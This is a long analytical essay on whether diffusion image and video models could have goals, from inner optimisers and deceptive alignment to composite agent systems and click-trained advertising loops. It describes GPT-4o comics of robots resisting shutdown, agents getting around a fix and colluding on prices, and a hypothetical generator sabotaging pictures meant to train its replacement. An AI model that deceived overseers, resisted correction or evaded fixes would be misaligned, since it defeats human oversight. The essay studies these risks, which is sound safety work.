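The test suggests that a diffusion model does not have a goal for the picture it produces. If a programmer changed a minus sign to a plus, the program would add the estimated noise at each step instead of subtracting it. A system that chose its outputs for their effect on the picture, and could see that effect, would start reversing its estimates. Nothing in diffusion training teaches a network to do that. The network would go on estimating noise, and the picture would fill with static, much as the rewired thermostat would freeze the house.

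An image generator is even less able to pursue effects outside the image, because each step uses only the noisy image and the prompt. If pink posters kept people away from last year's bake sale, the generator has no access to that information unless the organiser includes it in the prompt. It may then produce a green poster, but the organiser supplied both the aim of attracting people and the reason to avoid pink. Tuning the generator on a reward doesn't change this, because it receives no reward once training is over.

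### Several routes through a maze

The closest thing to deliberation that anyone has reported inside a diffusion model comes from video. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Video Reasoning*, dispute the idea that video models reason from one frame to the next. They worked mainly with a version of the open model Wan2.2 that other researchers had trained further on reasoning tasks. At each denoising step they extracted the model's current guess at the finished video:

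$$\hat{x}_0 = x_s - \sigma_s\, v_\theta(x_s, s, c)$$

Here $x_s$ is the noisy video at step $s$, $\sigma_s$ is the noise level, $c$ is the prompt, and $v_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the direction from the clean video towards noise. In a maze, the early guesses showed several faint routes at once, and all but one faded over later steps. In noughts and crosses, the model at first marked several squares as the winning move. Wang and colleagues inspected 200 examples by hand and found such overlapping candidates in 72% of them.

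Wang and colleagues describe how a video model solves a maze as exploring solutions and discarding the bad ones, which would make it a search. But averaging could explain most of this behavior. While the canvas is mostly noise, several routes remain possible, and a network trained on squared error predicts their average, which looks like several faint routes. They reply that the candidates are too coherent to be ordinary blur, and that the model trained for reasoning shows more of them than general video models do. But a model trained on mazes would presumably average over sensible routes, so averaging could also produce both results.

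Their experiments with noise don't show which of the two accounts is right either. Replacing every frame with noise at a single step cut the model's benchmark score from 0.685 to below 0.3, while corrupting one frame at every step did much less harm. This supports their claim that the work happens across denoising steps, but the comparison is uneven. Replacing every frame destroys the whole video at that step, while corrupting one frame leaves others the model can use to repair the damage.

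Even if the model does search, it searches for a video that fits the prompt, and the next prompt may ask for a different exit or for a video of a cat. A car's route finder likewise searches for a route to whatever destination the driver enters.

### The inner-optimiser hypothesis

Some researchers worry that a search of this kind could come with an objective of its own. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard account. It defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap is not an optimiser, because although it keeps water in the bottle, its designer did the searching. Hubinger and colleagues think image classifiers are generally not optimisers either.

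Training searches through possible weights, and it could find a network that runs a search of its own. Hubinger and colleagues call such a network a mesa-optimiser. Developers choose what training rewards, but they don't directly choose the mesa-optimiser's objective, which only has to produce good results during training. An agent trained in mazes where every door is red might have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and nobody can tell which until it meets a door of another colour.

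A toy model in the same paper shows when training would favour such a network. Let $P$ be the total optimisation that training can supply, measured in bits, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. There are $N$ kinds of situation, each needing a separate solution. Training can spend $f(x)$ bits on giving the network the ability to do $x$ bits of searching by itself, and spread the remainder over ready-made responses. The best choice is

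$$x^* = \arg\max_x \left[\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x\right]$$

In the toy model, diverse tasks favour inner optimisers, because ready-made responses for $N$ kinds of situation have to share the budget, while an ability to search helps in full in every one. If $x$ bits of search use up $f(x)$ bits of the budget, adding search improves performance until one further bit would use up $N$ bits, which is where $f'(x) = N$. For example, with an invented $f(x) = x^2$ and a budget of 1,000 bits, the best amount of search is $N/2$ bits, which is one bit for two kinds of situation and twenty bits for forty.

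Image generation meets the paper's conditions unevenly:

| What favours an inner optimiser | Image generation |
|---|---|
| Many situations that need separate solutions | Prompts vary enormously, but most rely on the same knowledge of light, faces and lettering. Mazes and crowded layouts fit better |
| Pressure towards compact solutions | Strong, since the network can't store an answer for every prompt |
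| A need to predict how people think | Slight for a cupcake, greater for a comic or for pictures tuned to please raters |
| Memory and time to compute | The canvas carries information between steps, but the number of steps is fixed and a plain generator keeps nothing afterwards |

CycleGAN learned to store information in the pixels of its street maps, so an image generator's canvas could also hold information that isn't visible. However, Hubinger and colleagues expect limits on running time to discourage models from learning to search internally, and developers of image generators work hard to reduce the number of steps. Hubinger and colleagues also suggest keeping training tasks narrow as a precaution, for example by using separate services of the kind Drexler proposed.

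Even a narrow model can contain an inner optimiser, however. The clearest one found so far is in a network that plays only the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, which makes it much narrower than any image generator. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a network plans. The network represents future moves in 59 groups of its internal values, extends routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and prunes those that hit a wall. Erasing the plan stored in those groups reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for 37 other groups. A separate study, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), also found signs of search in a Sokoban agent.

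The network's inner objective differs slightly from what training rewarded. The network lost 0.1 points for each move in training, but the values that represent routes don't depend on length, and the network tends to take shorter routes only because they connect first. Taufeeque and colleagues call the difference benign. They present the network as proof that inner optimisers with agent-like behaviour exist, and say it is still unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimise a goal.

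Sokoban is close to ideal for producing an inner optimiser because one wrong push can ruin a level, the network carries memory from move to move, and training rewarded it for the result of a whole game. Even so, the network's objective concerns boxes on a board. By analogy, an inner optimiser in an image generator would most likely have an objective about the picture, perhaps high contrast where people wanted legible text. This would be a nuisance, but a developer could see the problem.

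An image generator would need far more to hide a goal than to have one. Hubinger and colleagues list three conditions for deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training in order to pursue something else later. Its objective must extend beyond the next change to its weights, it must have some model of what training selects for, and it must expect the threat of modification to end. For example, a poster generator that secretly preferred pink would have to draw green posters for months so that it could draw pink ones after release. Ordinary diffusion training scores each picture separately, which gives a network no evident reason to acquire such a long-term objective, and the picture it is working on contains no information about the training schedule. A general language model that draws is a different case, because it may have read a great deal about how developers train language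 models.

### Comics about being shut down

In April 2025, Daniel Tan and the pseudonymous AI safety researcher eggsyntax published *Show, not tell*, an experiment in which they asked GPT-4o about situations such as being shut down or having its goals changed. They compared its answers as ordinary text, pictures of text and comics. They found sadness about shutdown in 2 of 12 text answers, 9 of 12 pictures of text and 11 of 12 comics.

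The samples are small, but the study gives fair evidence that GPT-4o expressed more sadness in pictures than in text. If format made no difference, a gap at least as large as that between 2 and 9 would turn up about once in 80 tries. The study gives hardly any evidence that comics are sadder than other pictures, because a gap like that between 9 and 11 would turn up by chance more than half the time.

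It was also sometimes hard to decide what a drawing expressed. In four comics about a mistaken goal, one reader of the study saw two robots that agreed to change, one that said "Wait", and one that stepped in after learning that its new goal was to wipe out mankind. In the same four, eggsyntax saw three cases of resistance, but conceded that the model mixes up who is speaking. The researchers say they erred on the side of caution when they labelled the pictures.

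They offered three explanations. The pictures might reveal what the model "really" believes, because OpenAI had trained its text answers to sound calm and had trained its pictures less. GPT-4o might adopt a somewhat different persona when it draws. The training data might also differ, since comics tend to contain more drama than prose. An OpenAI employee did say the company had applied little or no training on human feedback to image generation. eggsyntax considered this useful but "pretty far from direct evidence", and thought the idea of real beliefs was premature.

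Tan and eggsyntax also tried and failed to reproduce some viral examples of GPT-4o's pictures. People mostly share the pictures that startle them, so viral examples may not be typical. In the first days, it was also unclear which model had drawn a picture. Willison, in *introducing 4o image generation*, noted that some ChatGPT users were still getting images from DALL·E, at first with no on-screen notice.

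A commenter, CBiddulph, who had suggested that comics are more dramatic, tested whether the style of the request could explain the result without any pictures. When asked in text for a short handwritten note, GPT-4o gave similarly defiant answers. This is evidence against the idea that drawing bypasses the model's training, because that training should have worked in text. The style of the request could explain the defiance, since notes written as an AI about to be shut down are rarely cheerful. Comic scripts, also written as text, supported this explanation less, although they should be dramatic too if the genre is what makes comics dramatic.

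As another check, eggsyntax proposed using neutral questions, asking for text and comics about what would happen if someone picked up a toad, or if exports from Paraguay to Albania fell. A quick trial along these lines was inconclusive. Two results seemed to favour the drama explanation, another perhaps counted against it, and one was hard to interpret. After the follow-ups, eggsyntax reported being less certain about what was going on.

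### A drawing of resistance

Even if the comics do show something about GPT-4o, drawing a robot that locks out its programmers does not stop anyone from controlling or shutting down the model. The drawing shows what a robot would do, and GPT-4o made it because a user asked for it. OpenAI's agents in July 2026 did resist, by getting around a fix meant to stop them. An image generator might resist by spoiling drawings that it had reason to think would help train its replacement, while producing good ones for everyone else. Tan and eggsyntax did not test for anything like that.

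A model's statements can still be evidence about how it will act. If a model consistently describes resisting changes to its goals, its developers should check what it does when it runs an agent. Some people found the defiance rather admirable because the robots were often defending decent values. eggsyntax answers that developers mostly want to change a model's goals when those goals are bad, so a tendency to resist is worrying even if the goals in a particular test are good.

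The agent to check, though, is GPT-4o, a general model that can also draw. To answer the question about shutdown, it needs some notion of OpenAI, of being switched off, and of itself as the subject of the question, all of which it learned as a language model. A plain diffusion model given the prompt "a robot learns that it will be shut down" may well draw a drooping robot with a tear on its cheek because illustrators draw the scene that way, and few people would conclude from the image that the model was upset.

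Outsiders can't tell how closely GPT-4o's image generation is tied to its text generation. OpenAI says the feature is part of the model, but *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) found no definitive evidence about its design. If text and images share nearly all of the network's computation, sad comics are a reason to examine the text model more closely. If the two split early in the network, the comics may reflect little more than how people draw robots.

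### Whether bad behaviour spreads from pictures

A little fine-tuning on one narrow kind of data can make a language model misaligned on unrelated questions, though unevenly. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on risky financial data raised the share of misaligned answers given by Llama-3.3-70B from zero to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activations towards honesty reduced this to between 20.8% and 24.2%.

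No one appears to have published an equivalent for models that output images. Someone could fine-tune a generator on wiring diagrams with dangerous mistakes, then check whether its images of recipes and road signs also became harmful. The result would need careful interpretation, because narrow training can also spread a style. When Black and colleagues rewarded a model for matching its prompts, it produced cartoons. A native image generator would allow a cleaner experiment, in which developers fine-tune only its text output on bad advice and then examine its pictures.

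There seems to be no study showing a stand-alone image or video model keeping a goal across separate requests. The work on mazes comes closest, but each goal there lasted for only one video.

### An experiment to tell the explanations apart

A sad comic could come from a learned style, role-play or a stable preference. Testers could begin by putting matched situations into several formats. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) uses prompts that turn a given context into either a four-panel comic or a written story, and testers could follow the same pattern. The situations should include the model's own shutdown, a bakery that has to close, and the toad.

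Then the model needs a choice with a consequence. Testers could say that the border of its next picture decides which instructions it will have for the rest of the session: red keeps the present ones and blue replaces them. In half the runs they swap the colours. They should carry out whatever the border decides, so that the stakes are real, if small. The score is

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{red} \mid \text{red keeps}) + P(\text{blue} \mid \text{blue keeps})\big]$$

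A generator that draws red borders 80% of the time, whatever the consequence, scores $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.8 + 0.2) = 0.5$, the same as one that picks at random. The score differs from 0.5 only if the generator's choice of border depends on the consequence.

| Test | Learned style | Role-play | Stable preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comics about the bakery and the toad | About as gloomy as those about shutdown | Depends on the character | No link to the model's own shutdown |
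| Same question as text, note and comic | Mood follows the format | Mood follows the character the format suggests | Mood may vary, but the choice of border doesn't |
| Instruction to play a contented robot that welcomes change | Comics stay gloomy | Cheerful comics, and $S$ falls | Cheerful comics, and $S$ stays high |
| User asks for a blue border when blue replaces the instructions | Draws blue | Depends on the character | Sometimes draws red anyway |

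The last row comes closest to testing for resistance, because the model would have to give the user a worse picture to get the outcome it favored. A control with meaningless stakes, such as which of two random numbers the testers will write down, would show whether the word "keeps" alone was drawing the model to an option.

Role-play is the hardest of the three to rule out. A model that plays the same defiant robot in every format and under every instruction, even when this is somewhat worse for its users, would get the same scores as a model with a preference. The objection that goals depend on the observer's interpretation is strong here. Still, the difference between role-play and a preference would hardly matter to someone trying to change the model's instructions.

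## Whether combining models creates risks that the parts lack

A generator without goals can still work inside a system that pursues one. A composite system connects several models and programs so that the output of one steers another, and a controller decides what to do next. Combining parts adds abilities. For example, a language model connected to a printer can print letters. For safety, it matters whether testing the parts separately would have revealed the dangers of the whole system. That depends on which part makes the decisions and what the generator contributes.

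### An agent that orders pictures

An agent can call an image generator much as it calls a search engine. According to MacRumors' *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Images 2.0 With Thinking Capabilities and Better Text Rendering* (2026), OpenAI made Images 2.0 available in its coding agent, Codex, as well as in ChatGPT. The language model that runs the agent decides when to generate an image, writes the prompt and chooses where to send the file, while the generator only produces the file.

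*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that once a model can use tools, it can cause harm through its actions as well as its output, for example by reading private files or moving money before a person can step in. It adds that defences designed for a system that takes an input and returns an output can't simply be reused for a system that acts. For example, a filter that checks an image generator's prompts and pictures would allow a realistic picture of a flooded kitchen. If an agent then attaches that picture to an insurance claim for a dry kitchen, the result is fraud, even though the generator and the filter both worked as intended. Only a check that covers the whole task could catch the fraud.

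The picture's effect depends on whether people believe it. The same review cites a 2025 Microsoft study in which people identified AI-generated images correctly only 62% of the time. An agent that invents identities, as one did in AISI's cybersecurity exercise, could generate a face for each one to make the deception more convincing. The decision to deceive would still come from the language model.

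### How the parts of Images 2.0 add up

In the thinking mode of Images 2.0, a reasoning model plans the picture before the system draws it. The system can also search the web, produce up to eight pictures from one prompt, and check the results. The user still sets the task, but the reasoning model makes many of the decisions about the picture's content, and the generator carries them out.

OpenAI tested the thinking mode and the ordinary instant mode on the same 3,112 prompts, all written to provoke forbidden pictures. An automatic grader judged each picture ten times and used the consensus. On the first run, the thinking mode produced so few forbidden pictures that OpenAI repeated prompts to get enough to test its filters.

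| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Pictures that broke a content rule | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Share of these caught by the filter on pictures | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Share caught by the filter on prompts | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Share caught by at least one filter | 96.1% | 87.5% |
| Forbidden pictures that both filters missed | 27 | 58 |
| Safe outcomes, as a share of all pictures | 99.1% | 99.2% |

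If $v$ is the share of pictures that break a rule and $c$ is the share of those that the filters catch, the share that gets through is

$$v\,(1-c)$$

For the instant mode this is $0.220 \times 0.039$, or about 0.9%, and for the thinking mode it is $0.067 \times 0.125$, or about 0.8%. The complete systems are about equally safe on these prompts because the thinking mode generates forbidden pictures about a third as often, but the filters miss about three times as large a share of them. Someone who tested only the generators would therefore conclude that the thinking mode was three times safer, and someone who tested only the filters would conclude the opposite.

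OpenAI attributes the lower rate of forbidden pictures to training that taught the thinking model to turn a harmful request into a harmless picture. That training may also explain why the filters did worse. If the model handles the blatant requests, the remaining ones are subtler, and the filters are more likely to miss them too. The sharp drop in the share caught by the prompt filter fits this explanation.

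An engineer who tested the parts separately could therefore have badly underestimated how many forbidden pictures get through. Multiplying the thinking mode's 6.7% by the 3.9% that the filters missed in instant mode predicts that 0.26% of pictures will get through, about a third of the true figure. This calculation is only reliable when the parts fail independently. The two filters nearly do: independent filters with the same catch rates in thinking mode would together stop 87.9% of forbidden pictures, and these filters stopped 87.5%. But the thinking model and the filters seem to fail on the same requests.

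A figure for the whole system is also limited because it depends on the test. When OpenAI used Images 2.0 as a baseline for Images 2.5 in September, 1.64% of Images 2.0's results were forbidden pictures that reached the user, nearly twice the share found earlier.

All these numbers measure how well the system resists people who ask for forbidden pictures, not whether any part of it has goals. A reasoning model that pursued some aim of its own using only permitted pictures would score 100%.

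### Video models that move robots

In some robots, a video generator takes over the controller's job of turning what the camera sees into movements. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) presents DreamZero, a video model that generates a clip of what is about to happen together with the movements that will bring it about. Earlier work by Jang and colleagues (2025) and Luo and colleagues (2025) used video generators only to make synthetic footage of behaviours that no robot had yet performed, which developers could then use to train a controller.

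DreamZero's developers report that it handles new tasks and surroundings better than previous systems, and that it can adapt to a different robot after a few examples. It also learns from videos of other robots without any record of their movements. They write that, with this design, improving a robot is a matter of improving video generation. If that is right, advances in video generation can make robots more capable, even if the people making those advances have no interest in robots.

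*Action Images* (2026) goes further by representing the movements as images. Its video model shows the path of a robot arm from several viewpoints, and software recovers the movements from the pixels. There is no separate module for choosing actions. In trials with a real arm, the model produced usable movements for objects and rooms it had not seen before. This weakens the argument that an image generator is safe because it outputs only images, since this model's images control a robot arm.

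The same network can also act as a simulator or a controller. If engineers give it a set of movements, it generates a video of the result, and if they give it a video, it works out the movements.

Its main results so far are for open-loop control, in which the model plans from the first view and the arm carries out the plan without looking again. Closed-loop control uses each new view. With $g$ for the task, $o$ for views and $a$ for movements, as in the agent's loop, the difference is

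$$\text{open loop: } (a_1,\dots,a_T) = f(g,\,o_1) \qquad\qquad \text{closed loop: } a_t = f(g,\,o_1,\dots,o_t)$$

If someone moves the cup after the first view, an open-loop arm reaches for where the cup was, while a closed-loop arm can follow it. The developers say their system is not yet fully closed-loop. Once it is, it will take in outside information as it works, which a plain diffusion model never does.

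Connecting the model to an arm also changes the consequences of its errors. When Hong and colleagues' image model drew a duplicated limb or a warped tennis racket, the result was a bad picture. A similar mistake in a predicted path could make the arm hit a shelf, or a person. A subtler problem is that a model trained on footage learns what usually happens, and people usually want a robot to be more careful than that. But these models only move objects around. They can act but lack broad competence, and nothing suggests that they keep a goal after the task is over, so the danger resembles that of industrial machinery more than that of an AI system escaping human control.

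### Many specialists dividing the work

Broad competence could also come from many narrow systems working together. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis in *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025). They define AGI as a system that can do any task people routinely do, and think it might first appear as a network of agents, none of which is general by itself. The hypothesis builds on Drexler's idea of AI as a collection of services.

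They illustrate it with a financial report that none of four agents could have produced alone. Agent A asks agent B to find market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and profit figures, agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and agent A combines everything into a summary.

For such a network to become general, its agents must have different skills, which tends to happen when developers give them different tools and surrounding software. The agents also need shared protocols for finding each other and passing work along, and some already exist. Connecting them must be cheap, or companies will connect few of them. Finally, something has to match tasks to agents. An orchestrator like agent A can do this, but Tomašev and colleagues think the agents might also manage without one by borrowing or buying each other's skills directly.

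They worry most about a network that becomes general without anyone planning it. A company that builds a modular AGI on purpose can add safeguards as it goes, but an unplanned network may become general without anyone noticing, since there is no single system to test. A better orchestrator could also make the change sudden. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems, across a wide enough range of subjects, that none of their members can solve alone.

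The range of subjects is the hardest requirement to meet. A group that writes financial reports divides labour, as a bakery does, but it is far from doing everything people do. Tomašev and colleagues say their proposals are for a large future network, not today's agents. An image generator would add one skill to such a network, and most of the network's generality would have to come from elsewhere.

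### Why a mixed team can beat its members

A mathematical model by three Google DeepMind economists and AI researchers shows how much complementary skills might be worth. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026), in *Organizing Intelligence*, consider firms that need both coding and writing. A firm's competence is the harmonic mean of its members' average skills, $\bar{y}_1$ and $\bar{y}_2$:

$$L = \frac{2}{1/\bar{y}_1 + 1/\bar{y}_2}$$

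This kind of average stays low if either skill is low. A coder who scores 9 for coding and 1 for writing has a competence of 1.8, and so does a writer with the opposite scores. Together they average 5 for each skill, which gives a competence of 5. Two copies of the coder would still have a competence of 1.8, because they share a weakness. Imas and colleagues call the gain from mixing "mosaic intelligence".

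Coordination limits how large a firm should grow. In their example, the size with the highest output per worker is

$$m^* = \frac{1.75}{1-\bar{y}_*} - 1$$

where $\bar{y}_*$ measures how well the members work together. At 0.75 the best size is 6, and at 0.97 it is about 57. Above 1, each addition makes the others more productive and the firm has no best size. Applied to a patchwork, this suggests that better coordination could matter as much as better specialists.

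The numbers are invented, and Imas and colleagues stress that their scenarios are not forecasts. The scenarios also include only one type of AI, which firms can copy without limit, so the mosaics in them consist mainly of people. Averaging skills over all members also suits AI specialists poorly. Adding one writer to 99 coders raises the firm's competence only from 1.8 to 1.9, but a hundred agents that occasionally need a picture can all call the same image generator.

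Most of the evidence they collect on real teams of AI agents suggests that a working patchwork would be hard to build. They cite Cemri and colleagues, who found that such teams failed on 41% to 87% of tasks, and Kim and colleagues, who found that extra agents lowered performance on step-by-step planning by 39% to 70%. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 coordinated well enough to do damage, but they were general-purpose systems rather than narrow ones.

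A group of agents can also cause harm without becoming more capable. Suppose two neighbouring bakeries let agents set their prices, each told to maximise its own bakery's profit. If each agent learns that cutting its price provokes the other to do the same, both may keep prices high without communicating. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, call this agentic alignment drift and argue that testing agents one at a time can't detect it. Their own paper is a theoretical framework, but they cite experiments in which language models divided up markets without being told to. Whether such agents were aligned to begin with depends on whose wishes count, because each does what its owner asked while customers pay higher prices.

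The claim that a network of narrow systems could become generally intelligent is still theoretical, as is the model of mixed firms. Some experiments support the claim that agents can collude. Image generators have no special role in any of this work.

### An advertising system that learns from clicks

Advertising is a case where a picture-maker already works inside a loop with a goal. Suppose a cake shop uses a system that generates advertisements, shows them to people, and retrains on those that people clicked. If $p_k(x)$ is the share of pictures of type $x$ in round $k$, and $c(x)$ is the share of viewers who click on that type, then the pictures in the next round have the shares

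$$p_{k+1}(x) = \frac{p_k(x)\,c(x)}{\sum_{x'} p_k(x')\,c(x')}$$

The denominator makes the shares add up to 1. Say that 2.0% of viewers click on plain photographs of the cake, 2.2% click on prettier ones, and 3.0% click on pictures that make the cake look twice its real size. With these invented rates, the system changes as follows:

| Round | Plain | Pretty | Misleading | Average click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
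| Start | 80% | 19% | 1% | 2.0% |
| After 5 rounds | 68% | 26% | 6% | 2.1% |
| After 10 rounds | 43% | 26% | 31% | 2.4% |
| After 20 rounds | 2% | 4% | 94% | 2.9% |

The shop never asked for misleading pictures, and the generator has no representation of customers. Yet after twenty rounds nearly every picture is misleading, because the retraining optimises the pictures to get a reaction from people.

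Real systems are less crude, but several now train on clicks. *CTR-Driven Advertising Image Generation with Multimodal Large Language Models* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed with the Chinese online retailer JD.com. A language model writes a description of a background, and a version of Stable Diffusion draws it around a photograph of the product. Another model, trained on shoppers' past clicks, predicts which of two pictures will have the higher click-through rate (CTR), the share of viewers who click. These predictions serve as the reward in training. They were right 58.6% of the time on the company's data, compared with 50% for random guessing.

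Training on this reward alone reduced the share of backgrounds that advertising professionals judged suitable for the products from 84.2% to 59.7% over five passes through the training data. For instance, a sporty scene may sell running shoes, but the system might put the same scene behind cosmetics. Chen and colleagues added training examples that penalised descriptions unrelated to the product, which held the share at 79.8%. When the company added the resulting pictures to its site, clicks rose by 2% in a test with over 60 million views.

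In *Evolving Creatives with Clicks*, a later study from JD.com, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) stopped relying on a predictor because such predictors are often wrong. A language model suggested changes to existing advertisements, an image model made them, and the team published the edited advertisements and counted clicks. The team then used 68,704 pairs of suggestions as training examples, each pair for the same picture and with one suggestion that had led to more clicks than the other. In a week-long test with about 20 million views, the edited advertisements got 6.86% more clicks than the originals. Suggestions from Chen and colleagues' system raised clicks by 0.20% in the same test.

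Zhang and colleagues also ranked the pictures with automatic measures of beauty, and the rankings did not fully match the clicks. This is evidence that a system trained on clicks learns something other than how to make attractive pictures. Neither study measured whether shoppers were happy with what they bought, so the click figures can't separate clearer advertisements from misleading ones. In both studies' main live tests, professionals also reviewed the pictures before publication, a safeguard that the imaginary cake shop lacks.

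Other systems have tighter feedback loops. *Generative Modeling with Multi-Instance Reward Learning for E-commerce Creative Optimization* (2025) describes a live test that retrained the model daily on the latest 33 days of data. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026), a language model proposes variants of an advertisement and a predictor ranks them. Software then shows the leading candidates to real users, giving each a share of the views equal to its estimated chance of being the best. *One Size, Many Fits* (2026) tunes pictures to the click preferences of different groups of users, on the grounds that averaging over all users hides large differences.

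### Russell's argument about recommender systems

The computer scientist Stuart Russell has long warned about systems that train on people's reactions. His main example, in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* and in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, is the recommender systems that select what people see on social media. These systems are typically designed to maximise clicks. They can do this by learning what each person likes, but Russell argues that they can also do it by changing people so that they become more predictable. He thinks people with extreme political views are easier to predict, so the systems may push users towards extremes even though nobody intended it.

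Whether training rewards a system for changing a shopper's taste depends on the period over which clicks are counted. Suppose a shopper clicks on 3% of calm pictures and 2% of garish ones, but a week of garish pictures would raise the second figure to 5%. A system trained only on the current week's clicks will show calm pictures. At a hundred views a week, though, calm pictures get $3 + 3 = 6$ clicks over two weeks, and garish ones get $2 + 5 = 7$. A system trained on the two-week total will therefore show garish pictures, even though they get fewer clicks in the first week, because the change in the shopper's taste brings more clicks in the second.

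Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues make this point about long-term training in general in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They want designers to estimate how a system will shift users' preferences before releasing it, and perhaps to penalise such shifts in training. In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021), a standard algorithm that learns the long-term value of each recommendation found a strategy that worked by changing the preferences of simulated users.

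Evidence from real platforms is harder to find. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a sophisticated enough system would behave as Russell describes but doubts that current ones do. It argues that changing people is difficult, and that any gain from doing so might be too small to notice beside the gain from showing them what they already like. A reply pointed out that, for its notifications, Facebook had tried a form of reinforcement learning that can plan ahead, but it was unclear whether a short-sighted method would have worked as well.

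The two JD.com systems are trained by comparing pictures on the clicks each gets or should get, with no reward for how the shopper behaves next month. Daily retraining could still make longer-term effects influence the system. If garish pictures gave people a taste for garish pictures, next month's data would favour them, and the system would adapt to a taste it had helped to create, even though no single step aimed at this. Testing versions of the system against each other for a month, much as Gwern assumes Google does with its maps, could have the same effect.

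### Swapping the generator for an illustrator

One way to find the source of a danger is to imagine replacing the image generator with a human illustrator who draws whatever the instructions specify. If the danger would remain, the alignment problem lies in the controller, and retraining the generator would not solve it.

| System | Who decides | What the generator adds | With an illustrator instead |
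|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with an image tool | A language model | Convincing pictures | The agent can still deceive people and spend money |
| Images 2.0 in thinking mode | The user and a reasoning model | The finished picture | Harmful requests and plans remain |
| Robot run by a video model | The video model | The movements | There is no separate generator to replace |
| Network of specialists | An orchestrator, or no single part | One skill among many | Almost nothing changes |
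| Advertising loop | A prompt writer trained on clicks | Many versions of a picture | The loop still pursues clicks |

The advertising research comes close to this test. Chen and colleagues trained only the model that writes the descriptions, because they found that changing the description affected the picture far more than tuning the image generator did. The backgrounds stopped suiting the products, although the image generator had not changed. In the live test a year later, Zhang and colleagues used a different generator, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Image, and again trained only the model that gives the instructions. An illustrator given the same instructions would have drawn much the same unsuitable scenes.

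### Where the test fails

The test can't be applied when the generator and the controller are the same network, because replacing that network with an illustrator would remove the decisions along with the pictures. This is true of DreamZero and the robot arm, and it may be true of native image generation.

A danger can also disappear when a human illustrator replaces the generator, even if the generator isn't misaligned. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days. An illustrator who finished one every ten minutes, eight hours a day, would make 48 a day, so X would have needed about 10,000 illustrators, and many would have refused to draw strangers undressed. The generator quickly produced what users requested, but the harm was still misuse. To avoid mistaking misuse for misalignment, the comparison has to assume an illustrator as fast, cheap and compliant as the generator, which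 makes the imagined illustrator less like a human one.

The generator's knowledge causes a similar difficulty. If a user asks Images 2.5 for a diagram of a dangerous procedure, the generator itself may supply the facts, which an illustrator who knew no biology couldn't do. Replacing the generator with that illustrator would remove the danger. But the generator has done what the user asked, so the remedy would be to limit what it knows or what it draws for people.

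Sometimes the fault is in the generator, and the test is then informative. An illustrator asked for "a baker" might draw a man or a woman, but a generator that nearly always draws a man repeats that bias in every system that uses it. CycleGAN is harder to classify because replacing either of its two generators would have ended the deception. The fault seems to lie in the generator that drew the street maps, since a human mapmaker wouldn't hide an aerial photograph in one, but the hiding also depended on a second generator that could read the code.

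The two bakeries' agents could hire illustrators instead of using image generators for all their advertising and still keep prices high. The danger would remain even though no controller is at fault. Each agent obeys its owner, and examining either one alone would reveal nothing wrong. The remedy would have to apply to both bakeries at once, as competition law already does when humans set the prices.
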